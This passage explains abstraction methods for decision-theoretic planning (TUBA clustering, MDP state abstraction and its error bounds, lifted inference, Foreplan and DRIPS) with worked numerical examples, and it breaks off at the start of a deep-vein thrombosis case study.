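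TUBA's main measure is the utility span. For a class C and an option *a*, this is the largest difference in utility between members:

span(a, C) = max u(a, s) − min u(a, s), over all states *s* in C

The program then takes the largest span over all the options, because a class is judged by its worst case. In the infection example, the span under the original treatment is 80 − 60 = 20.

Searching through every possible grouping for the best one is intractable, so TUBA uses a standard clustering method that takes polynomial time. It starts with each state in its own class and repeatedly merges the two closest classes until only one remains. The record of these mergers is an abstraction hierarchy, with single states at the bottom. The distance between two states can be their utility span or their Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared utility differences across all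 options. Horvitz and Klein generally prefer to define the distance between two classes by their two most distant members, because this keeps the worst error within a class small.

Horvitz and Klein then let the user choose a cut-off, the largest span to allow. TUBA keeps only the mergers below it. A higher cut-off gives fewer, larger classes with less precise utilities.

The main example is a robot that collects trash in a university department. It may be in a hallway, closet, office, stairwell, restroom or classroom. It can recharge while scanning for trash, beep for help finding trash, wander and record where the trash is, or gather it. For each action in each place, its engineers give one score for how efficiently the robot collects trash and another for how quiet and unobtrusive it is. At first they weight efficiency at 0.9 and quietness at 0.1. They want to know which places the robot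 needs to tell apart so that they can build simpler sensors.

After a few weeks the department's administrator complains that the robot has been disrupting classes and meetings, and the engineers swap the two weights. These are the spans under both sets of weights, calculated from the published scores:

| Places in the class | Efficiency weighted 0.9 | Quietness weighted 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Office, classroom | 0.12 | 0.28 |
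| Office, restroom | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Office, classroom, hallway | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Office, classroom, restroom | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Hallway, stairwell | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Under the first weights, an office and a restroom differ mainly in how much trash the robot collects while recharging. The robot is equally unobtrusive doing this in either place, so the difference almost disappears under the second weights. With a cut-off of 0.4, the first weights put offices, classrooms and hallways in one class and leave the other three places separate. The second weights give three classes: offices, restrooms and classrooms; hallways and stairwells; and closets. Only the engineers' preferences differ between the two cases, since the building and the effects of the robot's actions are the same.

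The classes also depend on the measure of distance. Horvitz and Klein used Euclidean distance for the robot, which under the original weights narrowly places the hallway with the office and classroom. If TUBA had used the utility span, it would have paired the hallway with the restroom, because those two have a span of 0.38, while the hallway, office and classroom have a span of 0.39. Small revisions to the utilities or the method can therefore change a classification built this way.

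Horvitz and Klein applied TUBA to a utility model of lymph-node disease that covers 3,600 outcomes. When TUBA grouped diseases, it separated HIV from the others. When it grouped treatments, it put the treatment for HIV with those for infections and benign conditions. They explain that the AIDS treatments had relatively few side effects and that delaying treatment for many benign or infectious diseases did patients little harm.

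### The most a single choice can lose

The utility span limits how much an agent can lose by choosing with classes. Suppose no class has a span greater than δ under any option. For each option and class, the agent stores the midpoint between the highest and lowest utility. Every member's true utility is within δ/2 of that midpoint. If the class probabilities are correct, the agent's estimate of each option's expected utility is therefore off by at most δ/2, however the probability is divided within the classes. Let *a* be the best option and *b* the option with the highest estimate. Then

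EU(a) ≤ estimate(a) + δ/2 ≤ estimate(b) + δ/2 ≤ EU(b) + δ

so the agent loses at most δ by choosing *b*.

The loss can equal the whole span of utilities within a class. Suppose a class contains two states, and action *a* has utilities 80 and 60 in them while action *b* has 60 and 80. Both midpoints are 70, so an agent that compares midpoints could pick either action. If the first state is certain and the agent picks *b*, it gets 60 instead of 80, a loss of the full 20.

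An agent that stores averages instead of midpoints makes no error while the relative probabilities stay the same, but it can lose nearly 2δ if they change. For example, suppose *a* has utilities 98 and 78 in the first and second states, and *b* has 60 and 80, so both spans are 20. If the second state had 99% of the probability when the agent computed its averages, it stored 78.2 for *a* and 79.8 for *b*. If the first state turns out to be the true one, the agent picks *b* and loses 38. An agent that stored the midpoints, 88 and 70, would have picked *a*.

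When the options don't affect the class probabilities, the agent can tighten the limit on its possible loss by weighting each class's span by its probability. A class with probability 0.01 and a span of 10 then adds only 0.1 to the limit. An improbable class can therefore safely contain quite different states, unless the differences are as extreme as the disasters that make sampling unreliable.

For the robot, a cut-off of 0.4 guarantees very little, because all its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Horvitz and Klein offer a test that often identifies the best option anyway. The agent computes one option's expected utility using the lowest utility in each class, and every other option's using the highest. If the first option's expected utility is still at least as high as the others', that option is certainly the best. Under the original weights, a robot that knows only that it is in an office,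 classroom or hallway gets a utility of at least 0.73 by beeping for help and at most 0.70 by doing anything else. It should therefore beep, and knowing which of the three places it is in would not change that choice.

Under the new weights, the robot has to tell hallways and classrooms apart, so the same class would serve it badly. Beeping is worth more than recharging in a hallway (0.80 versus 0.56) but less in a classroom (0.17 versus 0.77).

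### Grouping states when choices follow one another

In a Markov decision process, states in the same class must have similar futures as well as similar immediate rewards. Two corridors may offer the same immediate reward for every action although only one leads to the exit.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) unified earlier ways of grouping states in a single framework. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) summarises their five types of abstraction and their results. A policy here is a rule that gives an action for each state.

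| What all members of a class share | Does the grouping preserve the optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| The reward of every action and its probability of leading to each class | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The long-run value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its long-run value | Yes |
| The best action | Not always |

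Each requirement implies the ones below it, so the classes can be larger further down the table. The last requirement is too weak because a class with one best action can still contain states of very different value. Suppose an agent can go left to a room worth 10 or right to a room worth 6. A third room, elsewhere in the building, is worth 0 but has the same best action as the left room. If the agent merges the left room with the third and weights them equally, the class is worth 5. The agent then goes right and gets 6 instead of 10. The other requirements would all keep these rooms in separate classes.

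The requirement at the top of the table is called bisimulation. Abel's example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end satisfies it. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect its reward or progress, so it can treat each row of squares as one state. If the hallway is 10 squares wide and 50 long, this reduces 500 states to 50. With four actions, each backward step of dynamic programming takes 500 × 500 × 4 = 1 million multiplications in the full model and 50 × 50 × 4 = 10,000 in the grouped one.

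An agent can find such classes without solving the decision problem first. It begins by grouping states with equal rewards. It then splits any class whose members differ in their probability of reaching another class, and repeats this until no class needs splitting. If only the exit row has a reward, the agent first separates that row from the rest, then the row next to it, and so on down the hallway. But this procedure works through the full table of states, which may be exponentially larger than the factored model it came from.

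Dearden and Boutilier's method avoids the full table by working on a factored model and dropping variables that have a negligible effect on utility. The time to build the smaller model doesn't grow with the number of states. In its basic version, the method keeps every variable that can influence a relevant one, so the smaller model is still a Markov decision process that standard programs can solve. The agent can carry out the resulting policy directly or use it as a set of default actions to improve when it has time to think.

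In the office robot example, dropping the tidiness of the laboratory would reduce 400 states to 80 and the table for each action from 160,000 entries to 6,400. If tidiness influences nothing else and only adds between 0 and 0.02 to the reward at each step, the policy for the smaller model is the best possible for coffee and mail. Any better policy can gain only through tidiness, so the robot loses at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 over ten steps.

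Dearden and Boutilier also describe a version that goes further by ignoring weak influences between variables, such as unlikely effects. They give error bounds for this version too, but warn that it is difficult to build such a model with a tight, predictable bound.

### How errors grow over time

In many environments no two states are exactly alike, so an agent that groups only identical states can't group any. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) asked how much an agent loses by grouping states that are merely similar.

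The result uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps from now counts γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. Let ε be the largest difference in optimal action value, for any action, between two states in the same class. Abel and his two colleagues proved that an agent which solves the grouped model and follows its policy in the real environment loses at most

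2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy, whichever state it starts from.

The proof has three steps. First, the action values in the grouped model differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ), because an error in the value of one class carries over into the values of the classes that lead to it. Second, the agent may overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one, so it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) with each choice. Third, the discounted sum of these losses over time is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

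Abel's thesis repeats this bound with the maximum reward as an additional factor, but the proof there gives the bound without it. The two versions are the same when the maximum reward is 1.

A bound on the loss gives the agent no useful information once it reaches the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which happens when ε is at least (1 − γ)/2.

| γ | Highest possible total | Largest possible loss when ε = 0.01 | ε at which the bound becomes uninformative |
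|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

With γ = 0.9, the agent may group states only if their action values differ by less than 0.05 on a scale that runs to 10, or 0.5% of the scale. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.005 on a scale that runs to 100. For an agent that looks far ahead, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if the states in each class have almost identical action values.

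Much of the loss in this bound comes from computing values inside the grouped model. If the agent knew the true optimal action values and stored their midpoints for each class, the argument for single choices would apply at every step. The agent would lose at most ε on each choice and ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the total loss would be 0.1 instead of 2. But an agent that knows the true values doesn't need the classes to find a good policy.

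An agent that doesn't know them can group states by the similarity of their rewards and transitions. Abel gives a corrected bound for this case, which other researchers obtained after they found a mistake in the original proof. Suppose that within each class, rewards differ by at most ε_R and the probabilities of moving to any given class differ by at most ε_T. With a maximum reward of 1, the loss is at most

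[2ε_R + 2γ · ε_T · (number of classes − 1)] / (1 − γ)²

With 50 classes and γ = 0.9, if rewards are identical and transition probabilities differ by at most 0.001, the bound is 8.82 out of a possible 10, because the small differences add up over all the classes the agent might move to.

These bounds cover the worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller. Abel tested grouping by optimal action values on three small simulated problems. In one of them, a taxi task, raising ε to between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value. At higher ε, the value fell sharply. Abel attributes this to the agent earning a reward only when it reaches a goal, which it can't do once the classes hide the information it needs. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so exact grouping merged no states. As ε rose, the number of classes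 and the value of the policy both fell gradually.

The program in these experiments estimated the optimal action values by dynamic programming before it grouped the states. The results therefore show that small models with good policies exist, but not that an agent can save computation by looking for them.

### The cost of finding the classes

Finding the smallest set of classes for a given tolerance is NP-hard in general, partly because similarity isn't transitive. If three states have action values of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 and the tolerance is 1, the middle state can share a class with either of the others, but all three can't share one. In a large problem, each decision about where to put such a state limits later decisions.

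Abel avoids this by dividing the range of possible values into equal intervals and grouping two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. The grouping of two states no longer depends on the other states, so the agent can build the classes by comparing each pair once. If the interval width is ε, the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)² still holds. But two nearly equal values may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. With four actions, this can produce up to 2⁴ = 16 times as many classes as the smallest possible set, and with the office robot's seven actions, up to 128 times as many.

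Even this method starts from the action values, so it saves computation only if the agent can reuse the classes. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh studies agents that reuse classes from tasks they have already solved. Walsh measures success as the average time needed to find an optimal policy from scratch, divided by the average time needed with help from an earlier task.

Abel proposes a similar method for an agent that faces a series of tasks drawn at random from some distribution. The agent solves a sample of the tasks and groups states that are similar in nearly all of them. If it accepts a 5% error rate, it can lose up to 15% of the highest possible value because of the exceptions.

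The tasks also need similar rewards. In the hallway example, 50 classes are enough as long as the only reward is for reaching the exit. If some tasks put a reward beside the left-hand wall, the agent's sideways position matters, and it may need all 500 states.

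## Evaluating interchangeable individuals as one group

An agent can sometimes group states without first looking them up or comparing them. For example, if 20 patients are alike in every respect that matters, a state in which only the first is ill is exactly as probable and as bad as one in which only the second is ill, so the agent can put both states in one class.

### Counting instead of listing

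Statisticians call individuals exchangeable if swapping any two of them leaves every probability the same. In a decision problem, the swap must also leave the utilities the same. The agent then needs to know only how many individuals are in each condition, not which ones.

Twenty patients who may each be ill or well have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, but the number of ill patients has only 21 possible values, from 0 to 20. Let q(k|a) be the probability, under option *a*, of any single state with *k* ill patients, and let C(20, k) be the number of such states. Then

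EU(a) = Σ C(20, k) · q(k|a) · u(a, k)

where the sum runs over the 21 values of *k*. For example, there are 1,140 states with three ill patients. If each patient is ill with probability 0.1, independently of the others, each of these states has probability 0.1³ × 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.000167, and together they have probability 0.19. Evaluating an option this way takes 21 utility look-ups, nearly 50,000 times fewer than in the flat model, and gives the exact answer.

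Lifting means computing once for a whole group of interchangeable individuals. Poole, Bacchus and Kisynski (2011), in *Towards Completely Lifted Search-based Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate it with a suspect who fits the description of a criminal. The probability of guilt depends on how many other people fit the description. Suppose one innocent person in 10,000 fits it, and everyone was equally suspect beforehand. The probability of guilt is then about 1/2 in a town of 10,000 people and about 1% in a city of a million. This calculation uses the size of the population and doesn't require evaluating the other residents one by one.

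If the individuals don't affect one another, the agent can often compute a result for one of them and raise it to the power of the population size. Computing a millionth power takes only about 20 squarings and a few other multiplications. Poole and colleagues show that in cases where reasoning about each individual separately takes polynomial time, lifting takes time polynomial in the logarithm of the population size.

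### Exchangeable but not independent

Counting also works when individuals affect one another. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, set out to explain why lifting can be fast even in models where every variable depends on every other. In one of their examples, each ordered pair of smokers, including each smoker paired with himself, makes a state e^1.5 (about 4.5) times as probable, so a state with *n* smokers has a probability proportional to e^(1.5n²). A given person smokes with probability 0.82 if nobody else does and 0.99 if one other person does.

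With 20 people, variable elimination would begin by building a table of 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries, because the first variable it removes is connected to all 19 others. But the number of smokers has only 21 possible values (0 to 20).

Niepert and Van den Broeck prove that an agent can compute probabilities in polynomial time if the individuals are exchangeable, the number of facts about each individual is fixed, and the agent can quickly find the probability of any single complete state. The number of facts matters because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of groups in which the agent has to count people. Two facts, such as whether a person smokes and whether they have cancer, give four groups, and three facts give eight.

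| Yes-or-no facts about each of 20 people | Complete states | Possible sets of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.1 trillion | 1,771 |
| 3 | 1.2 quintillion | 888,030 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 78 trillion |

Independence lets an agent divide one large calculation into several small ones, while exchangeability lets it merge equal terms within a calculation. If 20 patients fall ill independently but each has a different risk, the agent can divide the problem and describe all the patients with 20 probabilities. It can't merge states with the same number of ill patients, because those states can have different probabilities. With the smokers, it can merge states but can't divide the problem.

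Some models allow both. In another of Niepert and Van den Broeck's examples, the friends of smokers tend to smoke, and each of the 400 ordered pairs among 20 people may or may not be friends. Once the agent supposes who smokes, the friendships are independent. The pairs also come in only two kinds, those from a smoker to a non-smoker and the rest. The agent can therefore do the calculation for one pair of each kind, raise each result to the power of the number of pairs of that kind, and repeat this for each of the 21 possible numbers of smokers.

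### Planning for any number of boxes

For some goals, the agent doesn't need to know how many individuals there are. In BoxWorld, a standard test problem, trucks carry boxes between cities, and the agent earns a reward of 10 at every step when at least one box is in Paris. *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs* (Sanner and Boutilier, 2008) describes a version with three boxes, three cities and two trucks. It has 18 actions and 21 yes-or-no facts, which combine into over two million states, including impossible ones such as a box being in two cities at once.

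*Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order MDPs* (Boutilier, Reiter and Price, 2001) introduced a way to plan without listing every state and action. Like ordinary dynamic programming, the method works backwards from the last step, but it assigns values to logical descriptions, such as "some box is in Paris", that each cover many states. It is called first-order because the descriptions are written in first-order logic, which can express "some" and "every".

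Khardon and Sanner (2017), in *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, work through an example in which loading and unloading each succeed with probability 0.9, driving always succeeds, and the discount factor is 0.9. With one action left, the agent evaluates unloading as follows:

1. It works out what must be true before it unloads box *b* from truck *t* if some box is to be in Paris afterwards. Either some box is already there, or *b* is on *t* and *t* is in Paris.
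2. It computes the value of each case. If a box is already in Paris, the agent earns 10 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the next step, for a total of 19. In the other case it earns nothing now, and the expected reward at the next step is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1.
3. It chooses the best box and truck, so the second case becomes "some box is on some truck in Paris".
4. It compares unloading with the other actions and keeps the highest value for each description. Here, no other action does better.

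Repeating these steps until the values converge gives a complete policy. The agent checks the descriptions below in order and acts on the first one that is true.

| Description | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Some box is in Paris | Do nothing | 100 |
| Some box is on a truck in Paris | Unload it | 89.0 |
| Some box is on a truck elsewhere | Drive the truck to Paris | 80.1 |
| Some box is in the same city as a truck | Load it | 71.3 |
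| Some box is in one city and a truck in another | Drive the truck to the box | 64.2 |
| None of these | Do nothing | 0 |

These values follow from the probabilities in the example. The published list has different values in the third, fourth and fifth rows (80.0, 72.0 and 64.7), but the same actions. The policy is optimal for any number of boxes, trucks and cities.

The agent avoids listing states but does more logical reasoning. The descriptions grow longer at each step unless the agent simplifies them, and simplifying them can require theorem proving that takes a lot of computation. Sanner and Boutilier conclude that exact solutions are intractable for many problems of this type, and they use approximations instead.

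Some rewards also make it necessary to count individuals again. Suppose the agent earns 10 for every box in Paris, and each box that isn't on a truck disappears with probability 0.2 after the agent acts. If *n* boxes are in Paris, the expected reward after one action is 8n, or 8n + 7.2 if the agent can unload another box there. Khardon and Sanner knew of no general exact method for such problems. For a restricted class of problems, they describe an approximate method that never overestimates the true value.

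### Foreplan: acting on many individuals at once

The number of actions can also grow very quickly when an agent acts on several individuals at once. *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case called Foreplan. In the paper's main example, a mayor facing an epidemic can ban any set of residents from travelling. At each step, the mayor receives a reward of 1 for each healthy resident, −1 for each sick one and 2 for each one who travels.

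With 20 residents, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of bans. There are also 2⁴¹ states, or about 2.2 trillion, because each resident is sick or well and travelling or not, and the town either has an epidemic or doesn't.

Foreplan takes the groups of indistinguishable individuals from its input model and works out which facts to count together. It builds a graph with a node for each kind of fact and connects two nodes if their facts concern the same individuals and jointly affect a reward or what happens next. In the example, a resident's health at the next step depends on their present health and the epidemic, while their travel depends on their present travel and any ban. The mayor therefore needs the number of sick residents and the number of travellers, but not the number of sick travellers. This leaves 21 × 21 × 2 = 882 states. If working from home also affected a resident's risk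 of getting sick, Foreplan would have to count the residents in each of the four combinations of health and home working.

Actions also become counts. The mayor decides how many travellers and how many non-travellers to ban. If ten residents are travelling and ten are not, there are 11 × 11 = 121 options instead of more than a million.

Foreplan finds the probability of each change for one representative individual and multiplies by the number of ways it can happen. Suppose there is no epidemic and five of eight residents are sick, each of whom recovers with probability 0.6. There are 10 ways to choose three people from five, so exactly three recover with probability 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.35. If each of the three healthy residents gets sick with probability 0.2, the probability of ending up with two sick residents is 0.28, which is the sum of the probabilities of two old cases, one old and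 one new, and two new.

Finally, Foreplan computes the optimal values with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program has one unknown for each state and one inequality for each pair of state and action. For 20 residents, that makes 882 unknowns and 74,382 inequalities. The resulting policy is exactly optimal. The running time grows polynomially with the number of individuals, but exponentially with the number of sets of connected facts and with the size of the largest set. Foreplan is therefore best suited to problems with many individuals and few kinds of fact.

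The approximate version of Foreplan removes the exponential growth in the number of sets. It assumes that a state's value is a weighted sum of a few simple functions. Sanner and Boutilier had already applied this approach to logical descriptions in *Approximate Linear Programming for First-order MDPs*. In the epidemic example, the functions are a constant, the total reward from health and the total reward from travel, so the program only has to find three weights.

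Marwitz and colleagues prove that this version gives the same answer as approximate linear programming (ALP), an existing method, on the ungrouped model, so grouping the individuals adds no further error. They also show that, of the available weights, it finds those that minimize a weighted average of the errors in the values. Those errors can still be large if the simple functions are badly chosen.

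They compared both versions with ALP and with an exact planner that doesn't group individuals. The table shows the largest problem each method solved within the time limit.

| Problem | Time limit | Exact planner without groups | ALP | Foreplan | Approximate Foreplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic (residents) | 2 hours | 10 | 15 | 20 | 191 |
| Computer network (computers) | 2 hours | 11 | 12 | 64 | 94 |
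| BoxWorld (boxes, and as many trains) | 15 hours | 2 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

With 11 computers, Foreplan was over 44,000 times faster than the exact planner that doesn't use groups. Its limit of 20 residents in the epidemic problem shows that polynomial growth can still be steep. Each of the 74,382 inequalities can involve all 882 possible next states, for a total of up to about 66 million terms. With 40 residents, there would be about 50 times as many terms.

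Approximate Foreplan chose the wrong action in at most 3% of cases in the epidemic problem with up to ten residents, and in none in the network problem with up to nine computers. In BoxWorld, up to 85% of its actions were wrong. Marwitz and colleagues explain that their simple functions gave no value to boxes on trains, even though those boxes might be on their way to a more profitable city. They counted only wrong actions, so these percentages don't show how much utility the mistakes lost.

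### When individuals stand out

The agent has to split a group when it learns something that distinguishes some of its members. Poole and colleagues separate every individual named in the model or the evidence from the rest of the group. If five of the 20 patients turn out to have their own risks, the agent has to track each of them and count the other 15, which gives 2⁵ × 16 = 512 combinations instead of 21. With ten such patients there are 11,264 combinations, and with 20 the agent has to consider all 1,048,576 states.

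Evidence that sorts individuals into a few types adds less computation. If the agent learns only that five patients are over 65 and so at higher risk, it needs to count the ill patients in each age group separately, which gives 6 × 16 = 96 combinations. Some evidence reduces the computation. If a reliable test shows that three patients are ill and five are well, only the other 12 are uncertain, and the number of ill patients among them has 13 possible values.

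Evidence about relationships is harder to handle. Twenty patients form 190 pairs, and a record of which pairs have shared a room may distinguish every patient from the others, leaving none of them interchangeable. Niepert and Van den Broeck report that inference with this kind of evidence is #P-hard in general. For models whose rules each involve at most two individuals, inference still takes polynomial time if the number of pairs in the evidence stays below a fixed limit.

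Actions also distinguish individuals, though the distinction may be temporary. A resident under a travel ban differs from the others during that step, but only the resident's current condition matters at the next step, so Foreplan can count everyone together again. A vaccine with lasting effects would require the agent to also track whether each person has been vaccinated. If the agent otherwise tracks only whether each of 20 people is ill, this raises the number of possible combinations of counts from 21 to 1,771.

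### Individuals who are only roughly alike

An agent can treat similar people as one group even though they are rarely exactly alike. Sometimes this doesn't change the expected utility of any option. For example, if utility falls by 1 for each ill patient and every option treats all patients the same way, the agent can replace their individual risks with the average, because the expected number of ill patients stays the same.

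The agent can lose utility when it has to choose between individuals. Suppose ten patients each have a 0.3 risk of illness, ten others each have a 0.1 risk, and the agent has one dose of a drug that prevents the illness. If preventing one illness is worth 1, giving the dose to a high-risk patient gains 0.3 on average. An agent that treats all 20 patients as alike and picks one at random gains only 0.2 on average.

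Averaging can also cause the agent to misjudge how much the total may vary. If ten patients are certain to fall ill and ten are certain to stay well, exactly ten will need beds. An agent that gives each of the 20 an independent risk of 0.5 will calculate a 41% chance that more than ten fall ill, and may pay for extra beds that no one will need.

When the differences are small, the agent can bound the error. Suppose the patients fall ill independently, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each patient's true risk is within ε of the figure the agent uses for the group. The expected utility of an option is off by at most 20ε. If the true risks lie between 0.18 and 0.22 and the agent uses 0.2 for everyone, the error is at most 0.4. If it can divide the patients into four groups of five, with the risks in each group spanning only 0.01, and uses the middle of each range, the error is at most 0.1.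 But it must then evaluate 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations instead of 21.

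## Comparing whole classes of options before their members

An agent can group its options as well as the states of the world. A doctor may first consider whether to give an antibiotic, and only then which one. If the doctor decides against antibiotics, this saves the work of evaluating each one. But "give an antibiotic" has no single obvious expected utility, because the result depends on which antibiotic the doctor then chooses.

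### Three ways to value a class of options

Suppose family A contains four drugs with expected utilities 30, 40, 50 and 80, and family B contains four with 58, 60, 62 and 64.

| Value of the class | Family A | Family B | What the doctor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with equal weights | 50 | 61 | B is better if someone picks the drug at random |
| Best member | 80 | 64 | A is better if the doctor will find and use the best drug |
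| Range | 30 to 80 | 58 to 64 | Nothing yet, because the ranges overlap |

Jeffrey's rule gives this average by weighting each drug's value by the probability that the doctor would pick it. The average is the right value for the family if the doctor can't choose which drug is given, for example because the pharmacy dispenses whatever is in stock. A doctor who can choose shouldn't reject family A for its low average, since that would give up a drug worth 80. If the doctor were certain to pick that drug, A's average would rise to 80, but the doctor would first have to know which drug is best.

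An agent that will go on to choose the best member of a family should compare families by their best members, because this always leads to the family with the best option. But finding a family's best member usually means evaluating all of its members, which is the work that comparing families was meant to avoid.

An agent can often find a range that contains the expected utility of every option in a class without evaluating the options one by one. The range also contains any weighted average of those utilities. *Abstracting Probabilistic Actions* (Haddawy and Doan, 1994) applies the same fact to probabilities. If an agent takes one of two actions, the probability of any outcome lies between its probabilities under each. If one class's range lies entirely below another's, the agent can drop the lower class, because even its best option is worse than every option in the other.

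### How DRIPS describes a class of actions

Haddawy and Suwandi introduced DRIPS, the decision-theoretic refinement planning system, in 1994. It compares ranges of expected utility to find the plan whose expected utility is highest. A plan here is a sequence of actions, some of which may depend on earlier results, such as "treat if the test is positive".

DRIPS describes each action as a set of branches, each with a condition, an effect and the probability of that effect if the condition holds. *Decision-theoretic Refinement Planning in Medical Decision Making* (Haddawy, Doan and Kahn, 1996) gives the example of two tests for a blood clot in the thigh, ultrasound and impedance plethysmography, which detects clots electrically. Both give a positive result with probability 0.95 if there is a clot. If there is no clot, plethysmography gives a negative result with probability 0.90 and ultrasound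 does so with probability 0.98. Plethysmography costs $120 and ultrasound costs $300.

The user builds the abstract action "non-invasive test" by pairing the corresponding branches of the two tests. Each abstract branch gets a condition that covers both original conditions, a range that contains both probabilities and an effect that is true of both tests. The abstract test therefore costs between $120 and $300, and its probability of being negative when there is no clot is between 0.90 and 0.98. If one action has fewer branches, the user adds branches with probability zero to it. Software can do the arithmetic once the user has decided which actions and branches belong together.

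The planner uses these ranges to compute an expected-utility interval, a lower and an upper bound that contain the expected utility of every member. Suppose a patient has no clot, and the doctor gives a $5,000 course of anticoagulants if the test is positive. Counting only these two costs, the results are:

| Test | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plethysmography | 120 + 0.10 × 5,000 | $620 |
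| Ultrasound | 300 + 0.02 × 5,000 | $400 |
| Abstract test, best case | 120 + 0.02 × 5,000 | $220 |
| Abstract test, worst case | 300 + 0.10 × 5,000 | $800 |

If utility is the negative of cost, the interval is [−800, −220]. It contains the utilities of both tests but is more than twice as wide as the gap between them. The best case combines the price of plethysmography with the accuracy of ultrasound, a combination neither test offers.

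Plans with several abstract actions are harder to evaluate because, after the first one, the planner no longer has a single probability for each state. The probabilities depend on which concrete action the agent picks. Doan and Haddawy (1996), in *Sound Abstraction of Probabilistic Actions in The Constraint Mass Assignment Framework*, explain that their 1994 method could not handle such sequences for this reason. They replaced the single distribution with a tree that has a range of probabilities on each branch and a set of states at each end. They proved that this method is sound, meaning that the possibilities it computes for an abstract plan include everything that could result from any concrete plan in the class.

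The extra generality requires more computation. Suppose an abstract journey leaves a truck with between 2 and 6 gallons of fuel, and the effect of the next action depends on whether the truck has more than 3. The planner must follow both branches and allow each a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. If two conditions remain possible at every step, evaluating a three-step plan can take 2³ = 8 times as long as when only one is possible.

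### The search and its guarantee

The user arranges the actions in a network. Some links lead from an abstract action to its members, and others from a task to the steps that make it up. For example, "manage with non-invasive tests" consists of a non-invasive test followed by a treatment decision, and the test can be plethysmography or ultrasound. The search then works as follows:

1. DRIPS starts with one plan, which consists of the most general action.
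2. It chooses an abstract plan and replaces one of its abstract actions with each of that action's members, or with the steps that make it up.
3. It computes an expected-utility interval for each new plan.
4. It eliminates every plan whose upper bound is lower than the lower bound of some other plan.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no abstract plan is left.

This search can't eliminate the best plan. Let *b* be the best plan, P the class that contains it, Q any other class and *q* a plan in Q. Then

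upper bound of P ≥ EU(b) ≥ EU(q) ≥ lower bound of Q

so P's upper bound is never lower than Q's lower bound. The number of plans is finite, so the search eventually ends with only concrete plans. If the model gives exact probabilities for concrete actions, each of these plans has a single expected utility, and DRIPS eliminates all but the best. If several plans tie for best, it keeps them all.

The guarantee holds for any correct intervals, even wide ones, and for any order of refinement. Interval width and refinement order affect only how much work the search takes.

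An agent is again choosing among 12 treatments, in three families of four, for a patient with one of eight illnesses. Suppose the families have expected-utility intervals [60, 75], [30, 55] and [50, 70]. The agent immediately eliminates the second family, because its upper bound of 55 is below the first family's lower bound of 60. The agent then refines the first family and finds its members have expected utilities 62, 66, 71 and 74. No treatment in the third family can exceed 70, so the agent eliminates that family without evaluating its members and chooses the treatment worth 74.

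The agent has evaluated three families and four treatments, which makes seven evaluations instead of 12. The saving in look-ups is proportionally smaller, because each family's interval has two bounds. With eight illnesses, an interval takes 16 look-ups and a single treatment takes 8. The total is 3 × 16 + 4 × 8 = 80 look-ups, compared with 96 for the flat calculation.

The search takes 80 look-ups only if the agent already has each family's highest and lowest utility for each illness. Finding these from the individual treatments takes another 96 look-ups, but the agent can reuse them for other patients because they don't depend on how probable the illnesses are. If the search takes 80 look-ups for each of ten patients, the agent needs 96 + 10 × 80 = 896 look-ups instead of 10 × 96 = 960.

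### How the saving grows with the length of a plan

The saving is much larger when the agent plans three treatments in succession. In the best case, only one plan survives each refinement. The agent evaluates the plan that leaves all three treatments open, then compares three families and four treatments for each step:

1 + 3 × (3 + 4) = 22

The flat calculation evaluates 1,728 concrete plans with 8 look-ups each, for a total of 13,824 look-ups. The hierarchical calculation evaluates 18 abstract plans with 16 look-ups each, then four concrete plans with 8 each, for a total of 320.

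Haddawy and Doan give a more general formula. Suppose a concrete plan results from *m* successive choices, each among *n* members, so that there are n^*m* concrete plans. If a share *x* of the plans survives each round of elimination, the number of evaluations is

n + x·n² + x²·n³ + … + x^(m−1)·n^*m*

If one plan survives each round, *x* is 1/*n* and the sum is *n* × *m*. With *n* = 3 and *m* = 6, there are 729 concrete plans. The planner evaluates 18 plans if a third survive each round, 189 if two-thirds survive and 1,092 if they all do. In the best case, the number of evaluations therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of plans, but the saving shrinks quickly as more plans survive.

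### Managing deep-vein thrombosis

The largest test of DRIPS in these papers concerned deep-vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein of the leg. Part of the clot can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Anticoagulants reduce this risk, but they are expensive and can cause severe bleeding. In the model, 30% of patients with a suspected clot have one in the thigh, and treatment reduces the share of these clots that reach the lungs from half to a tenth.

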